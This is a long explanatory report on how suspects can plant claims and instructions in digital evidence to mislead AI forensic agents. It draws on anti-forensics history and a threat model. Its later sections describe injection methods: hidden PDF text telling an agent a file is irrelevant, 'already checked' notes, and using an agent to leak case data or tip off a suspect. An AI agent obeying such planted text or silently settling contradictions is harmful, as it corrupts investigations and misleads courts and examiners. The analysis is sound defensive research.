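# Planted evidence that misleads AI forensic and investigative agents

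## How AI agents examine digital evidence, and how planted text can affect them

Digital forensics means acquiring, examining and reporting on data from devices and accounts for an investigation, which may concern a crime, a lawsuit, an employee's conduct or a break-in to a company's network. The United States has at least 11,000 digital forensic laboratories, according to *Digital Investigation Techniques*, a review for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (Lyle, Guttman and colleagues, 2022). Examiners have recently begun to give part of the work to large language models. Some of these are forensic agents, which call tools to examine evidence over several steps with some autonomy.

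A language model that examines digital evidence often reads text written by the people under investigation. They can plant false content to mislead the model, or instructions that it may follow. Anti-forensics, meaning any attempt to reduce the availability or usefulness of evidence to an investigation, is older than language models, but the risk that a system examining the evidence will follow instructions in it is new.

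### From the seized device to the report

Suppose police seize a laptop under a warrant. Attaching its disk to another computer can alter it, because an operating system may open files as it starts up. The examiner therefore connects the disk through a write blocker, a device that blocks any command that would change the contents, and copies the data into an image file. The examiner then computes a cryptographic hash, a short value derived from the whole file. Any change to the file changes the hash, and nobody can feasibly construct a different file with the same hash, so an examiner can recompute it months later to check whether the image has changed. The examiner stores the image safely and works on a copy.

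Write blocking is usually impossible on phones, as Lyle and colleagues explain, and the stored data may change at any time. Some methods require the examiner to load a tool onto the phone, which overwrites part of its memory. The examiner also has to disconnect the phone from the network so that nobody can alter its data remotely. The resulting copy may contain the entire memory, or only the messages, contacts and other items that the extraction tool supports.

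In the examination that follows, software parses the file system and application databases, recovers deleted material where it can, and extracts artifacts. An artifact is any trace that an examiner can interpret, such as a file, a message, a timestamp or a scheduled task. The examiner searches for keywords, compares file hashes with those of known contraband, and arranges events on a timeline. In the analysis stage, the examiner builds an account of what happened and should weigh other explanations, including the possibility that someone other than the user planted false evidence on the device. The process ends with a written report.

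*Prompt Injection Through Forensic Evidence* (Breitinger, Gruber and colleagues, 2026) places language models in the examination, analysis and reporting stages, after the evidence has been acquired. The models read the working copy, so they cannot damage the preserved original, but they can affect which items the examiner looks at, what those items seem to mean and how the report describes them. Breitinger and colleagues consider reporting the most sensitive stage because everyone in the case ends up relying on the report.

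### What the model does, and what it is allowed to do

The same paper distinguishes four roles, in order of increasing autonomy:

- The model translates requests. An examiner asks in ordinary language for the deleted files on a disk, and the model produces the command for an existing forensic tool and relays the output.
- It does triage, a first sorting of evidence by relevance or danger, and writes summaries. Long chat logs and file listings are the usual material.
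- It interprets, for example by linking people across messages or reconstructing a sequence of events. *Towards a standardized methodology and dataset* (2025) proposes a way to score models such as ChatGPT on timeline tasks, using data from Windows 11 with known answers. Henseler and Meconi (2025), in *Deep Reasoning and Large Context Windows*, describe models that take in an entire case file at once, connect scattered evidence and propose hypotheses.
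- It works autonomously: it plans an analysis, calls a tool, reads the result and chooses the next call, with limited oversight.

The roles differ in how easily a person can catch a mistake. An examiner can check a translated command by reading it, but to check a summary of a two-year chat log, the examiner has to read the whole log, which is the work the summary was meant to save.

A model's permissions are separate from its role, which determines how much the model decides. Permissions determine whether it can only read files or can also write and delete them, run programs, or reach a network. An autonomous agent with read-only access can take fifty steps, but the worst it can do is reach a wrong conclusion. A model that only translates requests could wipe a folder if someone connected it to an unrestricted command line. Breitinger and colleagues therefore hold that permissions, more than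 the role, limit the harm an attack can do. Working on a copy of the evidence helps only partly, because an agent with network access could still send case data out of the laboratory.

### Connecting a model to forensic tools

Much of the recent software relies on the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard through which a model discovers and calls external tools. The AI company Anthropic introduced it in November 2024. *Chances and Challenges of the Model Context Protocol in Digital Forensics* (Hilgert, Jakobs and colleagues, 2025) describes how it works. The examiner types into a host, the application that runs or contacts the model. A client inside the host connects to a server, a small program that provides access to a data source or a forensic tool. The server provides a list of tools, each with a name and a description. The model picks one and fills in the parameters, and the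 server runs it and returns the result to the model as text.

Hilgert and colleagues give the example of a request to list the deleted files on a disk image. A minimal server lets the model run any command from The Sleuth Kit, a standard set of forensic programs. The model can then make a mistake in choosing the toolkit, writing the command or interpreting the asterisk that marks a deleted file in the output. A more restricted server offers one tool that only lists deleted files, so the model just has to choose whether to call it. The researchers recommend this narrower design for examining artifacts because programmers can test and document the server separately from the model.

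Narrow tools make an agent less likely to misread the format of evidence, but they do not change who wrote the content. Even a tool that lists deleted files perfectly returns file names that the disk's owner chose.

Hilgert and colleagues also want forensic servers to be strictly read-only, and they note that general-purpose database servers often are not. For incident response, which means investigating a break-in during or soon after it, they describe a much more powerful server. It would be installed on a running machine and would let a model end user sessions, close network connections or kill processes.

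### Products and prototypes in 2026

Several working systems fill these roles. One is Genesis, an agent from Cellebrite, which sells phone-extraction software to police forces. Cellebrite opened early access in March 2026 and general sales in June, and reports more than 800 early users in about 300 agencies (Cellebrite, 2026). The company says Genesis analyses more than 35 evidence formats, including call records, messages, images, video and audio, and shows where in the evidence each finding comes from. It says investigators remain responsible for validating the results. The customer cases in Cellebrite's autumn release (2026) include one search through two years of recorded jail calls and another through 400 hours of doorbell video. These are a vendor's accounts of its own product, but they suggest how much material is involved, and investigators are unlikely to review everything the agent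 passed over.

Autopsy, a widely used forensic program built on The Sleuth Kit, takes a more cautious approach. It has included an MCP server since version 4.23.0, and according to the manual chapter *MCP (Claude Desktop) Integration*, a connected model can read a case without changing it. Breitinger and colleagues counted 18 tools, all read-only. The model does nothing until the examiner types a question. If the examiner wants to tag an item the model has pointed out, they must do so by hand, although Autopsy may allow the model to tag items in future.

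According to the manual, the usual host, Anthropic's Claude Desktop application, asks the user before each tool call, but other hosts may ask less often. A default installation sends case data to Anthropic's servers. The read-only rule covers only Autopsy's own tools. An examiner who wants the agent to save notes to disk has to attach a second server that can write files, and the same model can then use both sets of tools.

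Investigators use Velociraptor to query and collect data from many live computers across a network, instead of working from a preserved image. Independent developers have built MCP bridges to it. *Velociraptor MCP* is, by its own description, a proof of concept. PolicyLayer, a firm that sells controls for such tools, has a catalogue entry also titled *Velociraptor MCP*, which lists 28 tools for a community server of that name and classes two of them as able to modify data. *Megaraptor MCP*, by the developer wagonbomb, gives an assistant wider powers, including scheduled collection from many machines, arbitrary queries and the installation of Velociraptor itself. On a live machine, investigators have no hashed original to rely on, and an intruder may still be active while the model queries it.

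Timesketch, an open-source program for analysing timelines of log events, also has an agent. Kantchelian, van Dantzig and Kramer (2025), in *Autonomous Timeline Analysis and Threat Hunting*, presented a version built on Google's Sec-Gemini that searches logs for signs of compromise without predefined attack signatures. They tested it on data from 100 real compromised systems and reported that it found most of the log records belonging to an attack (high recall) and raised few false alarms (high precision). Analysts can inspect the agent's findings in a panel inside Timesketch.

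The most autonomous designs are still experiments. The SANS Institute, a security training organisation, created Protocol SIFT to connect agents to more than 200 incident response tools through MCP and invited programmers to build on it. The SANS Institute (2026) announced in August that 90 practising responders had run 1,775 evaluations of 123 entries. The institute has not validated Protocol SIFT for use in legal proceedings.

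### One stream of text

The language model inside each of these systems takes in one sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token. The host application assembles the sequence from the vendor's standing instructions, followed by the examiner's question and then whatever text the tools return from the evidence. Markers can show where one part ends and the next begins, but they are also tokens. Developers train models to give instructions priority over data, but this is a learned tendency that can fail.

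An agent uses the output of each step as input to the next. When it reads a file, the file's text becomes part of the model's input, and the model predicts what should follow, which may be a sentence in the answer or another tool call. A line in the file can therefore influence either one.

Security researchers call the resulting attack indirect prompt injection. The attacker places instructions in content that a model will read, so that the model acts on them as if its user had given them. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced the concept in *Not what you've signed up for*. Until then, researchers had mostly assumed that the attacker was the person typing. Greshake and colleagues showed that an attacker with no access to the conversation could leave text in a web page, an email or a code repository for the model to retrieve. They demonstrated this on Bing's chatbot, which then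 ran on GPT-4, and on code-completion tools. They argued that retrieval blurs the line between data and instructions, so that processing untrusted text comes to resemble running an untrusted program. The models they attacked are now out of date, but models still receive data and instructions in a single stream of text.

Databases once had a similar problem. A website that looks up customers by name sends its database a command in the language SQL. If the programmer pastes the visitor's input straight into the command, a visitor can type a fragment of SQL instead of a name and the database will execute it. Programmers solved this with parameterised queries. The program sends the command with a blank in it and supplies the visitor's input separately, so the database never interprets that input as part of the command.

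In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C warns security staff against treating prompt injection like SQL injection. In his view, current models enforce no boundary between instructions and data, and prompt injection may never have a complete fix of the kind that SQL injection has. He advises designers to assume that the model can be confused and to restrict what it can do, an approach that several of the later defensive designs follow. His argument concerns what can be guaranteed, and it doesn't establish how often a particular model will follow planted text. That rate depends heavily on the model and the text, and it has to be measured.

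### Claims and instructions

A person can plant either a claim or an instruction. Suppose an employer uses a model to screen CVs. One applicant lists a degree she never earned. This is a planted claim, which is false or misleading content that a person or model is meant to believe. Another applicant adds a line, invisible on the printed page, that tells the model to approve him for interview. This is a planted instruction, which is text that the model reading it is meant to obey. The false degree could fool a human recruiter as easily as the model, but a recruiter who discovered the hidden line would see an attempt at cheating and feel no pull to comply.

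A filter that looks for instructions will not catch a false claim to a degree. Only a check against another source, such as the university's records, will expose it. Planted claims are also the more familiar danger in forensics, where suspects have long altered timestamps to create an alibi. Lyle and colleagues concede that such changes may be hard to detect and that finding them depends on the examiner's skill.

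In practice, the line between the two can shift depending on whether a deterministic tool, a human examiner or a model processes the evidence at a given stage. Breitinger and colleagues give the example of a note stating that someone has already checked a file and found it irrelevant. A human examiner treats the note as a claim and may verify it, but a model may take it as a reason to skip the file, which has the same effect as an order. The researchers add that nobody can tell from the text alone how a model will treat it, so a defender cannot know in advance which countermeasure applies.

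### Evidence the suspect wrote

Forensic examiners cannot avoid hostile text as other users of language models often can. A recruiter can throw out a suspicious CV, and an email assistant can leave a stranger's message unopened. But an examiner is investigating the suspect's messages, notes and files, and a passage that looks strange or deliberately hidden calls for closer reading. Breitinger and colleagues describe the evidence as under the attacker's control by definition, and the examiner as obliged to read it.

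"By definition" is a rule for designing systems, not an estimate of how many suspects plant text for models. Much of what is on a phone comes from other people, and most of that was meant only for the conversation it was part of. How much of the evidence a suspect controls also varies by case. An intruder in a company's network may control only certain fields in logs that the company's own systems produce, while the owner of a seized laptop may have had years to arrange nearly everything on it. A third party who wants to frame or clear the owner can also plant material on the laptop.

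A suspect can plant text on a device before investigators seize it, without access to the laboratory and without knowing when or whether a model will read it. The forensic image then preserves that text along with everything else on the disk. A matching hash proves that the image has not changed since the examiner made it, so it cannot reveal text that was planted earlier.

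## The historical record: anti-forensics before language models

Examiners were dealing with wiped disks and altered files before researchers agreed on a name for the problem. *SoK* ("systematisation of knowledge"), a review article by Schneider, Ramming and colleagues (2026), collects eight definitions of anti-forensics published between 2005 and 2016. One of the first, by Peron and Legary in 2005, covered attempts to limit how investigators identify, collect, collate and validate electronic data. Harris objected in 2006 that this left out the analysis of the evidence. Breitinger and colleagues still use his broader definition, which refers to the availability or usefulness of evidence.

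### Categories of anti-forensics

Harris listed four methods: destroying evidence, hiding it, eliminating its sources and counterfeiting it. Rogers's list, published the same year, was based more on the tools people use and included attacks on the forensic process itself. The two lists match roughly as follows.

| What the person does | Example | Harris (2006) | Rogers (2006) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Destroys evidence | Overwrites a deleted spreadsheet so that recovery software finds nothing | Destroying evidence | Artifact wiping |
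| Hides evidence | Stores a file in an area of the disk that the file system rarely uses | Hiding evidence | Data hiding |
| Obstructs its creation | Switches off a program's activity log before using the program | Eliminating evidence sources | No separate category |
| Counterfeits evidence | Changes a document's timestamp to support an alibi | Counterfeiting evidence | Trail obfuscation |
| Attacks the tools | Leaves a file on a phone that crashes the program reading it | No separate category | Attacks against the forensic process or tools |

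Trail obfuscation is the loosest match, because it also includes tampering with logs merely to make someone's activity hard to follow.

Conlan, Baggili and Breitinger extended Rogers's list in 2016 after cataloguing 308 tools. They added a category for possible signs of anti-forensics, which covers everyday programs designed for other purposes that can obstruct an investigation, such as encryption apps and remote-wiping services.

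That category raises the question of intent, which Schneider and colleagues treat as decisive. A cloud provider that deletes old data to save money makes investigators' work harder, but an intruder who deletes logs to avoid being caught is practising anti-forensics. For the same reason, they no longer count phones' default encryption as anti-forensics. An examiner usually has to infer intent from the traces themselves, so a missing log can fit either explanation.

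Breitinger and colleagues have since extended these classifications to language models, but the older lists already covered attacks on a person's judgement. Liu and Brown, also in 2006, named the data, the tools and the analyst as the three targets.

### Two reviews of the research

Schneider and colleagues searched three databases of academic papers up to July 2024 and got 12,853 results. They narrowed these to 1,680 by screening titles and abstracts, then kept the 123 whose main subject was anti-forensics. Falsifying or manipulating data was the most common technique, with 42 papers, followed by hiding data (29), attacking forensic tools or methods (25) and wiping artifacts (19). Some papers fall into more than one of these categories. About half of the research concerned data storage, chiefly computer disks and file systems. Most of the papers covered countermeasures, with 57 dealing only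 with countermeasures and 30 also covering anti-forensic techniques. The other 36 dealt only with anti-forensic techniques.

Several of these papers describe experiments in which students and professionals tried to falsify browser traces or the contents of a computer's memory without anyone noticing. This proved hard because each change created an inconsistency somewhere else, which the forger then had to repair. Someone who backdates a document, for example, may also have to alter the log of when the word processor ran.

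Schneider and colleagues found no papers on anti-forensics directed at AI systems that investigators use. Only three of the 123 papers they reviewed dealt with adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to make a machine-learning classifier give the wrong answer. They think the field greatly underestimates this risk, since investigators increasingly use classifiers to find images of child abuse. Their search ended in mid-2024 and covered only papers with an explicit forensic context, so it would have missed general work on prompt injection.

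The second review, also from 2026, focuses on phones. In *SoK*, Okoye, Karim and colleagues started with 798 records from the Scopus database and ended with 197 studies published between 2005 and 2024, including seven found by following citations. They extracted 938 mentions of particular techniques from these studies. Fabricating data was the most common, with 146 mentions, compared with 57 for wiping files, and 90 of the 146 were in studies from 2019 or later. Okoye and colleagues read this as a shift from erasing evidence, which leaves a suspicious gap, to planting something plausible in its place.

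The shift may reflect what researchers study more than what suspects do. Of the 197 studies, 83 are about images, video and audio, where forgery is the natural topic. Okoye and colleagues acknowledge that their counts reflect research interests rather than how often people use each technique. They identify 18 studies of "AI-driven" anti-forensics, all on multimedia, in which the forger uses machine learning to generate a fake, remove the traces of editing or get past an automatic detector.

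For phones, the review covers the traces that remain after someone has tried to delete, hide or alter data. Of 31 studies devoted to mobile devices, 27 tested an anti-forensic technique, and 18 of those reported traces that an examiner could recover. Okoye and colleagues counted 93 separate traces in the 18 studies: 48 in storage private to a single app, 27 in areas belonging to the operating system, 13 in backups or the cloud, and five in external or shared storage.

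Nineteen of the 93 were in SQLite databases or their write-ahead logs. Many apps keep their messages in SQLite, which can record each change in a separate log before merging it into the main database. A deleted message may survive in that log. In one of the 18 studies, Salamh and colleagues used the log to recover deleted WhatsApp messages that common forensic tools had missed.

Okoye and colleagues conclude that anti-forensics on phones tends to displace evidence and rarely erases all of it. The 93 traces in their review are a useful guide to where an examiner should look, but they can't show how rare complete erasure is, because the reviewers excluded nine studies that reported no measurable remains. For ten of the 18 studies, the review's table has no information on whether the traces persisted, for instance through a restart. Android phones account for 84 of the traces and iPhones for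 nine.

### Olympic Destroyer

On 9 February 2018, malware disrupted the opening of the Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea. The Games' website went down, so people could not print their tickets, and reporters at the ceremony lost wireless access. Analysts named the malware Olympic Destroyer and began looking for its author.

Investigators found too many possible culprits. Talos, Cisco's security research group, found that the malware checked for a file with a name similar to those used in an earlier bank attack by Lazarus, a hacking group widely linked to North Korea. The malware also erased large files by wiping only the first 4,096 bytes, as a Lazarus tool did. Another security firm, Intezer, found that 18.5 percent of the code overlapped with a password-stealing tool used by APT3, a group associated with China, and that one function had previously appeared only in malware from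 APT10, another group associated with China. Other features resembled NotPetya, the destructive malware of 2017.

Most of these clues were weak on their own. The APT3 tool was based on Mimikatz, which anyone can download. Other researchers had already published the Lazarus file names and wiping routine, so an impostor could have copied them. Recorded Future's *Targeting of Olympic Games IT Infrastructure Remains Unattributed* (2018), published five days after the attack, warned that such a mix of overlaps might be a false flag.

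One clue that looked much stronger was the Rich header, a small undocumented record that Microsoft's software for building Windows programs inserts near the start of each file. It lists the tools that produced the program and how many components each one contributed. Researchers at the security company Kaspersky reported on its site Securelist that Olympic Destroyer's file-erasing component had exactly the same Rich header as a known Lazarus sample. If the header was genuine, the same people had probably built both programs.

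The researchers then compared the header with the rest of the file. According to the header, the programmer had used Visual Studio 6, a development package from the 1990s. But the program referred to a Windows component that did not exist when Microsoft released that version, and it contained start-up code that only Visual Studio 2010 produces. The researchers built a nearly identical program with Visual Studio 2010 and got a completely different header. They concluded that someone had copied the header from the Lazarus sample into the finished file.

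A second version of the malware supported this. Someone had uploaded it to a malware-scanning service on the afternoon of the attack, and its Rich header appeared genuine. According to its timestamp, it was created less than two hours after the attack on hotels in Pyeongchang. Kaspersky's researchers suggest that the attackers were in a hurry and forgot to forge the header, though this depends on the timestamp being accurate.

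The forged header misled any analyst who relied on it alone. Kaspersky noticed the match on 13 February but did not name Lazarus because the match seemed too good to be true, and later checks confirmed that the clue was false. Kaspersky's *The Olympic False Flag* still called attribution an open question, while noting some methods previously seen with Sofacy, a Russian-speaking group.

Governments blamed a different Russian unit. The UK government's *UK exposes series of Russian cyber attacks against Olympic and Paralympic Games* (2020) names Unit 74455 of the GRU, Russian military intelligence, with at least 95 percent confidence, and says the unit tried to pass itself off as North Korean and Chinese hackers. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged* (2020) accuses two of the officers of developing parts of Olympic Destroyer. These are charges, not convictions.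 Daily Sabah (2020) reported that Moscow has repeatedly denied the allegations.

Talos saw the episode as a reason to distrust attribution based on software alone. It also said that publicly accusing the wrong group can do political harm, because the real attacker can cite the analysts' mistake in its own denials.

### Bhima Koregaon

In the Bhima Koregaon case in India, the disputed evidence consists of documents on the defendants' own computers. The case followed violence in the Maharashtra town of Bhima Koregaon in January 2018. The Pune police, and later the National Investigation Agency (NIA), accused 16 people, including lawyers and academics, of conspiring against the state. Letters from the laptop of Rona Wilson, an activist, were central to the case. Police had seized the laptop on 17 April 2018.

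Arsenal Consulting, a Massachusetts digital forensics firm, examined the evidence for the defence. It reported in February 2021 that an attacker had access to Wilson's laptop for more than 22 months before the police raid and planted ten incriminating letters on it, according to The Tribune's *Evidence planted in Bhima Koregaon accused Rona Wilson's computer* (2021).

The attacker had used NetWire, a program for controlling a computer remotely, which keeps encrypted logs of what it captures. As The Wire reported, Arsenal wrote its own software to find and decrypt these logs anywhere on the laptop. It recovered complete or partial logs for 57 days between late 2016 and the day of the seizure. The logs recorded Wilson browsing websites, entering passwords and writing emails. Arsenal also recovered communications between the laptop and the attacker's server from data that Windows had saved to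 disk when the laptop hibernated.

Two more reports followed that year. In the second, Arsenal attributed 22 files on the laptop to the attacker and stated that nobody who used the machine directly had created or opened them, as Jalihal reported for The Reporters' Collective. In the third, Arsenal examined the computer of another defendant, the lawyer Surendra Gadling, and traced its NetWire infection to an email from February 2016, according to The Register (2021).

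The authorities rejected the first report. According to NewsClick's *Forensic Report Finds Malware Use to Plant Evidence Against Jailed Activists*, an NIA official called the report an attempt to tarnish the investigation and the evidence. The official said the government's forensic laboratory in Pune had reported nothing to suggest that anyone had planted evidence or broken into Wilson's device. A press release published in Mainstream Weekly as *The NIA's 'No Malware Found' Response to New Forensic Report* (2021) called the NIA's response a sign of ineptitude.

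The official's argument is convincing only if the Pune laboratory looked for an intrusion using methods that could have found this one, and Arsenal needed purpose-built software to read the logs. Arsenal was working for one side, so its conclusions should be treated with caution. But it described specific logs and files that an independent examiner with a copy of the disk could check.

Who controlled the malware is a separate question. An extract in The Times of India's *Did hacker-for-hire mercenary gangs target Bhima Koregaon-16?* raises two possibilities, police involvement and hired hackers. It also reports that SentinelLabs, a security research group, found that the same attacker had many unrelated victims over several years and was still active in 2022.

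Wilson's lawyers used Arsenal's first report to ask the Bombay High Court to release him and quash the charges. The case was still in the courts in July 2026, when a Supreme Court judge withdrew from hearing Gadling's request for bail, according to The Siasat Daily's *Elgar Parishad* (2026). Joshi's *Mumbai Court rejects NIA plea to cancel bail of four accused* reports that a special court in Mumbai has refused to cancel the bail of four other defendants.

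If Arsenal is right, an outsider put the most damaging documents on the laptop without its owner knowing. A faithful copy of the disk would contain those documents and the remains of the malware that delivered them. An examiner who read the documents but didn't look for malware would have had little reason to doubt them.

### Signal and Cellebrite

Moxie Marlinspike, the founder of the encrypted messaging app Signal, reported serious weaknesses in two Cellebrite forensic tools in *Exploiting vulnerabilities in Cellebrite UFED and Physical Analyzer from an app's perspective* (moxie0, 2021). UFED copies the data from a phone to a Windows computer, and Physical Analyzer parses the copied files so that an examiner can browse them.

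Both programs have to process files from third-party apps in many formats. Such software is prone to flaws that let a malformed file make the program run code hidden in the file. Marlinspike and his colleagues obtained a Cellebrite kit and found that it lacked standard protections against these attacks. The kit included video-processing components from 2012 that had missed more than a hundred security updates.

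They reported that a specially formatted file in any app on a phone could run whatever code its author wanted on the computer scanning that phone. The code could change the report about that phone, and every past and future report on the same computer, without detectable changes to timestamps or checksums. In their video, UFED reads a file that only makes a message appear on the examiner's screen. Code that can do anything on the computer can also alter reports, but Marlinspike did not publish an altered report or say that anyone had tampered with a real case.

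He was also not a neutral tester, since Cellebrite had recently announced that it could extract Signal messages from unlocked Android phones. Stanford CIS (2021), the Center for Internet and Society at Stanford Law School, describes his post as apparent retaliation. He offered to give Cellebrite details of the flaws if it told phone makers about the flaws it uses to extract data. He also announced that Signal would start placing files in some users' app storage, and said their only purpose was to "look nice". Readers took this as a hint that those phones might carry such an attack.

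According to the Stanford analysis, the finding mattered even without a known victim because people buy these tools to produce evidence that a court can rely on. Schneider and colleagues also argue, more generally, that a vulnerability in forensic software can damage the credibility of its results even if nobody exploits it. A matching hash would provide limited assurance here, because it protects the copy of the phone's data and the report is a separate document. An examiner with doubts could extract the phone's data again on a clean computer with a different product, if the phone was still available and unchanged.

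Of the three cases, this one is closest to a planted instruction, because content on the phone changes what the examiner's software does. But Cellebrite's programs ran the hidden code because of programming errors, which the company could find and correct. A language model has to respond to text to work at all, so there is no comparable error to correct.

### Classifiers in forensic products

Machine learning entered forensic software before language models did, mainly to sort pictures. A classifier assigns labels such as "weapon" or "nudity" so that the examiner can start with the images most likely to be relevant and see fewer distressing ones. Sanna, Regano and colleagues (2024) tested two commercial tools, Magnet AI and Excire Photo AI, in *Exploring the Robustness of AI-Driven Tools in Digital Forensics*. Magnet AI is part of the forensic program Magnet Axiom. Excire Photo AI works with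 X-Ways Forensics and can search for a well-known person by name or for faces similar to one the examiner selects.

To test Magnet AI, the researchers put 200 images on a USB stick in four batches of 50, including real nudity, pornographic comics and clothing printed with naked bodies. They also staged three Facebook Messenger conversations about sex, drugs and weapons, each with more than 100 messages, and extracted them from an Android phone. Some messages used plain words and others used slang.

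Magnet AI recognised many of the real nude images but missed some that were very similar to ones it caught. It labelled some printed clothing as nudity, even where a person could easily tell the difference. Among the pictures from the phone, it classified an image of grapes as drugs.

Its chat analysis flagged none of the messages, whether explicit or in slang. The feature's stated purpose covers only sexual conversation and grooming, so its failure to flag the messages about drugs and weapons is unsurprising, but its failure on the conversation about sex is more serious.

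In a search for Brad Pitt among 20 pictures, Excire returned three genuine photographs and two deepfakes, which are realistic fakes made with AI, and missed three other deepfakes. Sanna and colleagues count the two it returned as errors. These could badly mislead an examiner trying to establish where someone had been, though an examiner collecting every picture of a face might want them. Searches by name or by face also returned people with no evident resemblance to the person sought.

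The samples were small, and the researchers chose unusual material without altering it specifically to fool either product. Their results show that the classifiers make mistakes on unfamiliar content, but not how easily a suspect could cause such mistakes on purpose. They do cite a 2018 experiment in which Aditya and colleagues used adversarial examples to get offensive images past Image Analyzer, another commercial forensic classifier.

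A classifier produces only labels, so an attack on it can only change those labels. The attack can make Magnet AI mislabel a picture, and an examiner who relies on the labels may then never open the picture, but it cannot make the classifier skip the next folder or send a file over the network. A forensic agent also chooses which tool to call next, and text in the evidence can influence that choice. Breitinger and colleagues found no classical anti-forensic attack aimed at a reader that treats evidence as instructions, so the older research contains no estimate of how often such an attack would succeed.

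The older cases are more informative about planted claims. Kaspersky exposed the forged header by comparing it with the program around it, and Arsenal based its account of the letters on logs the attacker had left behind. An agent could in principle make the same comparisons if its tools gave it access to both sources and it kept checking after finding a plausible answer. Nobody knows how often forgers fool even human examiners, because undetected forgeries are never documented.

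## Theoretical analysis: what an adversary could plant and who would notice it

Breitinger and colleagues published a new classification in October 2026 because the older ones did not cover software that might follow instructions in the evidence. It starts from a threat model, which describes who might attack a system, what they want, what they know and what they can access.

### The adversary

The adversary may be the suspect, an accomplice, or a third party who wants to frame or clear someone. If Arsenal is right about Rona Wilson's laptop, the intruder who put the letters there was such a third party. Breitinger and colleagues assume that the adversary is rational and wants to change the investigation's findings, not just damage data.

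An adversary's motive may be to influence the result of the case, to affect the investigation while it is going on, or to compromise the laboratory beyond the present case. Most of the specific objectives are familiar from older anti-forensics. These include suppressing true evidence, fabricating false evidence, pinning an act on the wrong person, disrupting the analysis, and discrediting the forensic tool so that a court doubts its results. Language models make a new objective possible, which is to have the examiner's own system act after the seizure, such as by sending out case data or alerting the suspect that someone is reading the device. This works only if the agent can write files or reach a network.

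An adversary can attack the analysis by bribing or deceiving the examiner, exploiting a flaw in the forensic software, poisoning the model's training data, or shaping the evidence. Breitinger and colleagues study only the last method, the one open to an ordinary suspect. Most suspects can't reach the training data or model weights, and bribery is not specific to language models.

An adversary who attacks through the evidence normally acts before the seizure, and what they plant has no effect until something reads it. The researchers mention that a single planted item could also affect later, unrelated investigations if a laboratory retrains its model on past cases or keeps a shared store of material that the model consults in every case. They leave this possibility out of their study too.

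### What an outsider can know

The threat model distinguishes three levels of adversary knowledge. At the lowest level, the adversary knows only that an investigation might happen. With partial knowledge, they know what kind of tool the investigators use or what the model does, such as summarising chat logs. With full knowledge, they know the product, the model inside it, the workflow and the system prompt (the vendor's standing instructions to the model).

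A vendor ships the same prompts and workflow to every customer, so anyone who obtains a copy can study them. As Breitinger and colleagues point out, an adversary who correctly guesses which product the police will use comes close to full knowledge without inside access to an investigation.

David C advises organisations to log failed tool calls, because attackers will probably have to refine an attack by trial and error, and the failures can reveal it early. The laboratory loses this warning if the adversary practises offline on a private copy, because those failures don't appear in its logs.

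The argument has limits, two of which the researchers acknowledge. The adversary's copy has to match the version the laboratory uses, and vendors probably change their prompts with each release. An adversary who doesn't know which product the investigators will use needs an attack that works on several. The examiner's question and any extra tools attached to the agent also vary from case to case, and nobody can copy those in advance. The value of offline study therefore depends on how well an attack works despite these differences, which Breitinger and colleagues leave to future work.

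They also write that shared prompts have no equivalent in classical anti-forensics, which seems too strong. Moxie Marlinspike found the flaws in Cellebrite's software by examining a kit he had obtained, and a flaw in a product's code is also shared by everyone who runs that version. Prompts are harder to fix, though, because rewriting one doesn't guarantee that the model will resist the same text next time.

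### Four questions and five techniques

Breitinger and colleagues call the deterministic tool, the human examiner and the model "readers" of the evidence. The tool follows fixed rules, the examiner interprets and judges, and the model does some of both. But the model is less reliable than the tool and less consistent than the examiner in treating evidence only as evidence. Laboratories nevertheless treat it as a trusted part of the process, like their validated software.

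The researchers then follow a piece of evidence through the examination and ask at each step what an adversary could have done to it. In paraphrase, the questions are:

1. Does the evidence still exist when the examination begins? If not, the technique is destruction. The suspect may have wiped it, or set up a trigger in advance, such as a phone that erases itself after repeated failed attempts to unlock it.
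2. Does the reader find it? If not, the technique is hiding. Encryption hides a file from everyone, but a model that accepts only text will also miss whatever appears only in a picture.
3. Can the reader process all of it? If not, the technique is obstruction. A malformed file may crash a parser, and a very large case may exceed what a model can take in at once, so that the software drops part of it without warning.
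4. What does the content do to the reader? If it leads the reader to a false conclusion, the technique is modification. If it makes the reader act on the adversary's behalf, the technique is injection.

Modification includes both forged evidence and genuine evidence placed in a misleading context, such as a real receipt planted to support a false alibi. The reader of this evidence works correctly but still reaches the wrong conclusion. Planted claims count as modification, unlike planted instructions, which count as injection.

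Injection predates generative models, although Breitinger and colleagues describe it as the only technique those models introduce. Their definition includes exploits that take over a program, and they cite Marlinspike's work on Cellebrite as an example. Generative models add the ability to do this with ordinary text. Marlinspike's file also fits awkwardly into the four routes, since it would arrive as evidence on a phone but exploit a flaw in the forensic software, a route the researchers set aside.

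Destruction affects every reader alike, but the other technique labels apply to one piece of evidence and one reader at a time. The paper illustrates this with a PDF that a suspect wants overlooked. The suspect adds an instruction to the PDF's text, invisible on the displayed page, that tells the agent the file is irrelevant. This is injection for a model that reads the extracted text, and hiding for an examiner who looks at the page and sees nothing unusual. The technique label differs because it describes the effect on a reader, while the suspect's objective, the location of the text and the method of concealment stay the same.

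The remedy depends on whether the problem is that the model follows hidden passages or that examiners don't see them. A laboratory could show its examiners every hidden passage and still have a model that follows them. If the model ignored the passages but the laboratory didn't show them to examiners, the examiners might never learn that the suspect had tried to mislead it.

### The perception gap

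Readers perceive evidence differently for two reasons. First, the same item can show different content to different readers, as with the PDF. Second, some readers depend on the output of an earlier stage. The model works from what the tools extract, and the examiner may see much of the case only through the model's answers.

Breitinger and colleagues sort manipulations into three states, depending on the reader. A manipulation is visible if the reader notices it in routine work, hidden if the reader processes the item but cannot recognise the manipulation from that item alone, and unreachable if the reader cannot examine the item at all. Better procedures or comparison with other evidence can reveal a hidden manipulation, but an unreachable one requires a new capability, such as software that recognises text in images. A perception gap exists when the same location and method of concealment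 produce different states for different readers or combinations of readers.

One of the paper's two examples is a photograph whose GPS coordinates contradict the scene it shows. The coordinates are stored in EXIF, a block of metadata that cameras and phones can attach to a picture. A parsing tool extracts them accurately but does not analyze the scene. An examiner doing a routine review looks at the picture and may never open the metadata, and the coordinates look plausible on their own. Only comparing the two reveals the conflict. Breitinger and colleagues regard the model as the only reader in a position to do that, and they say the attack succeeds if the model resolves the conflict without reporting it.

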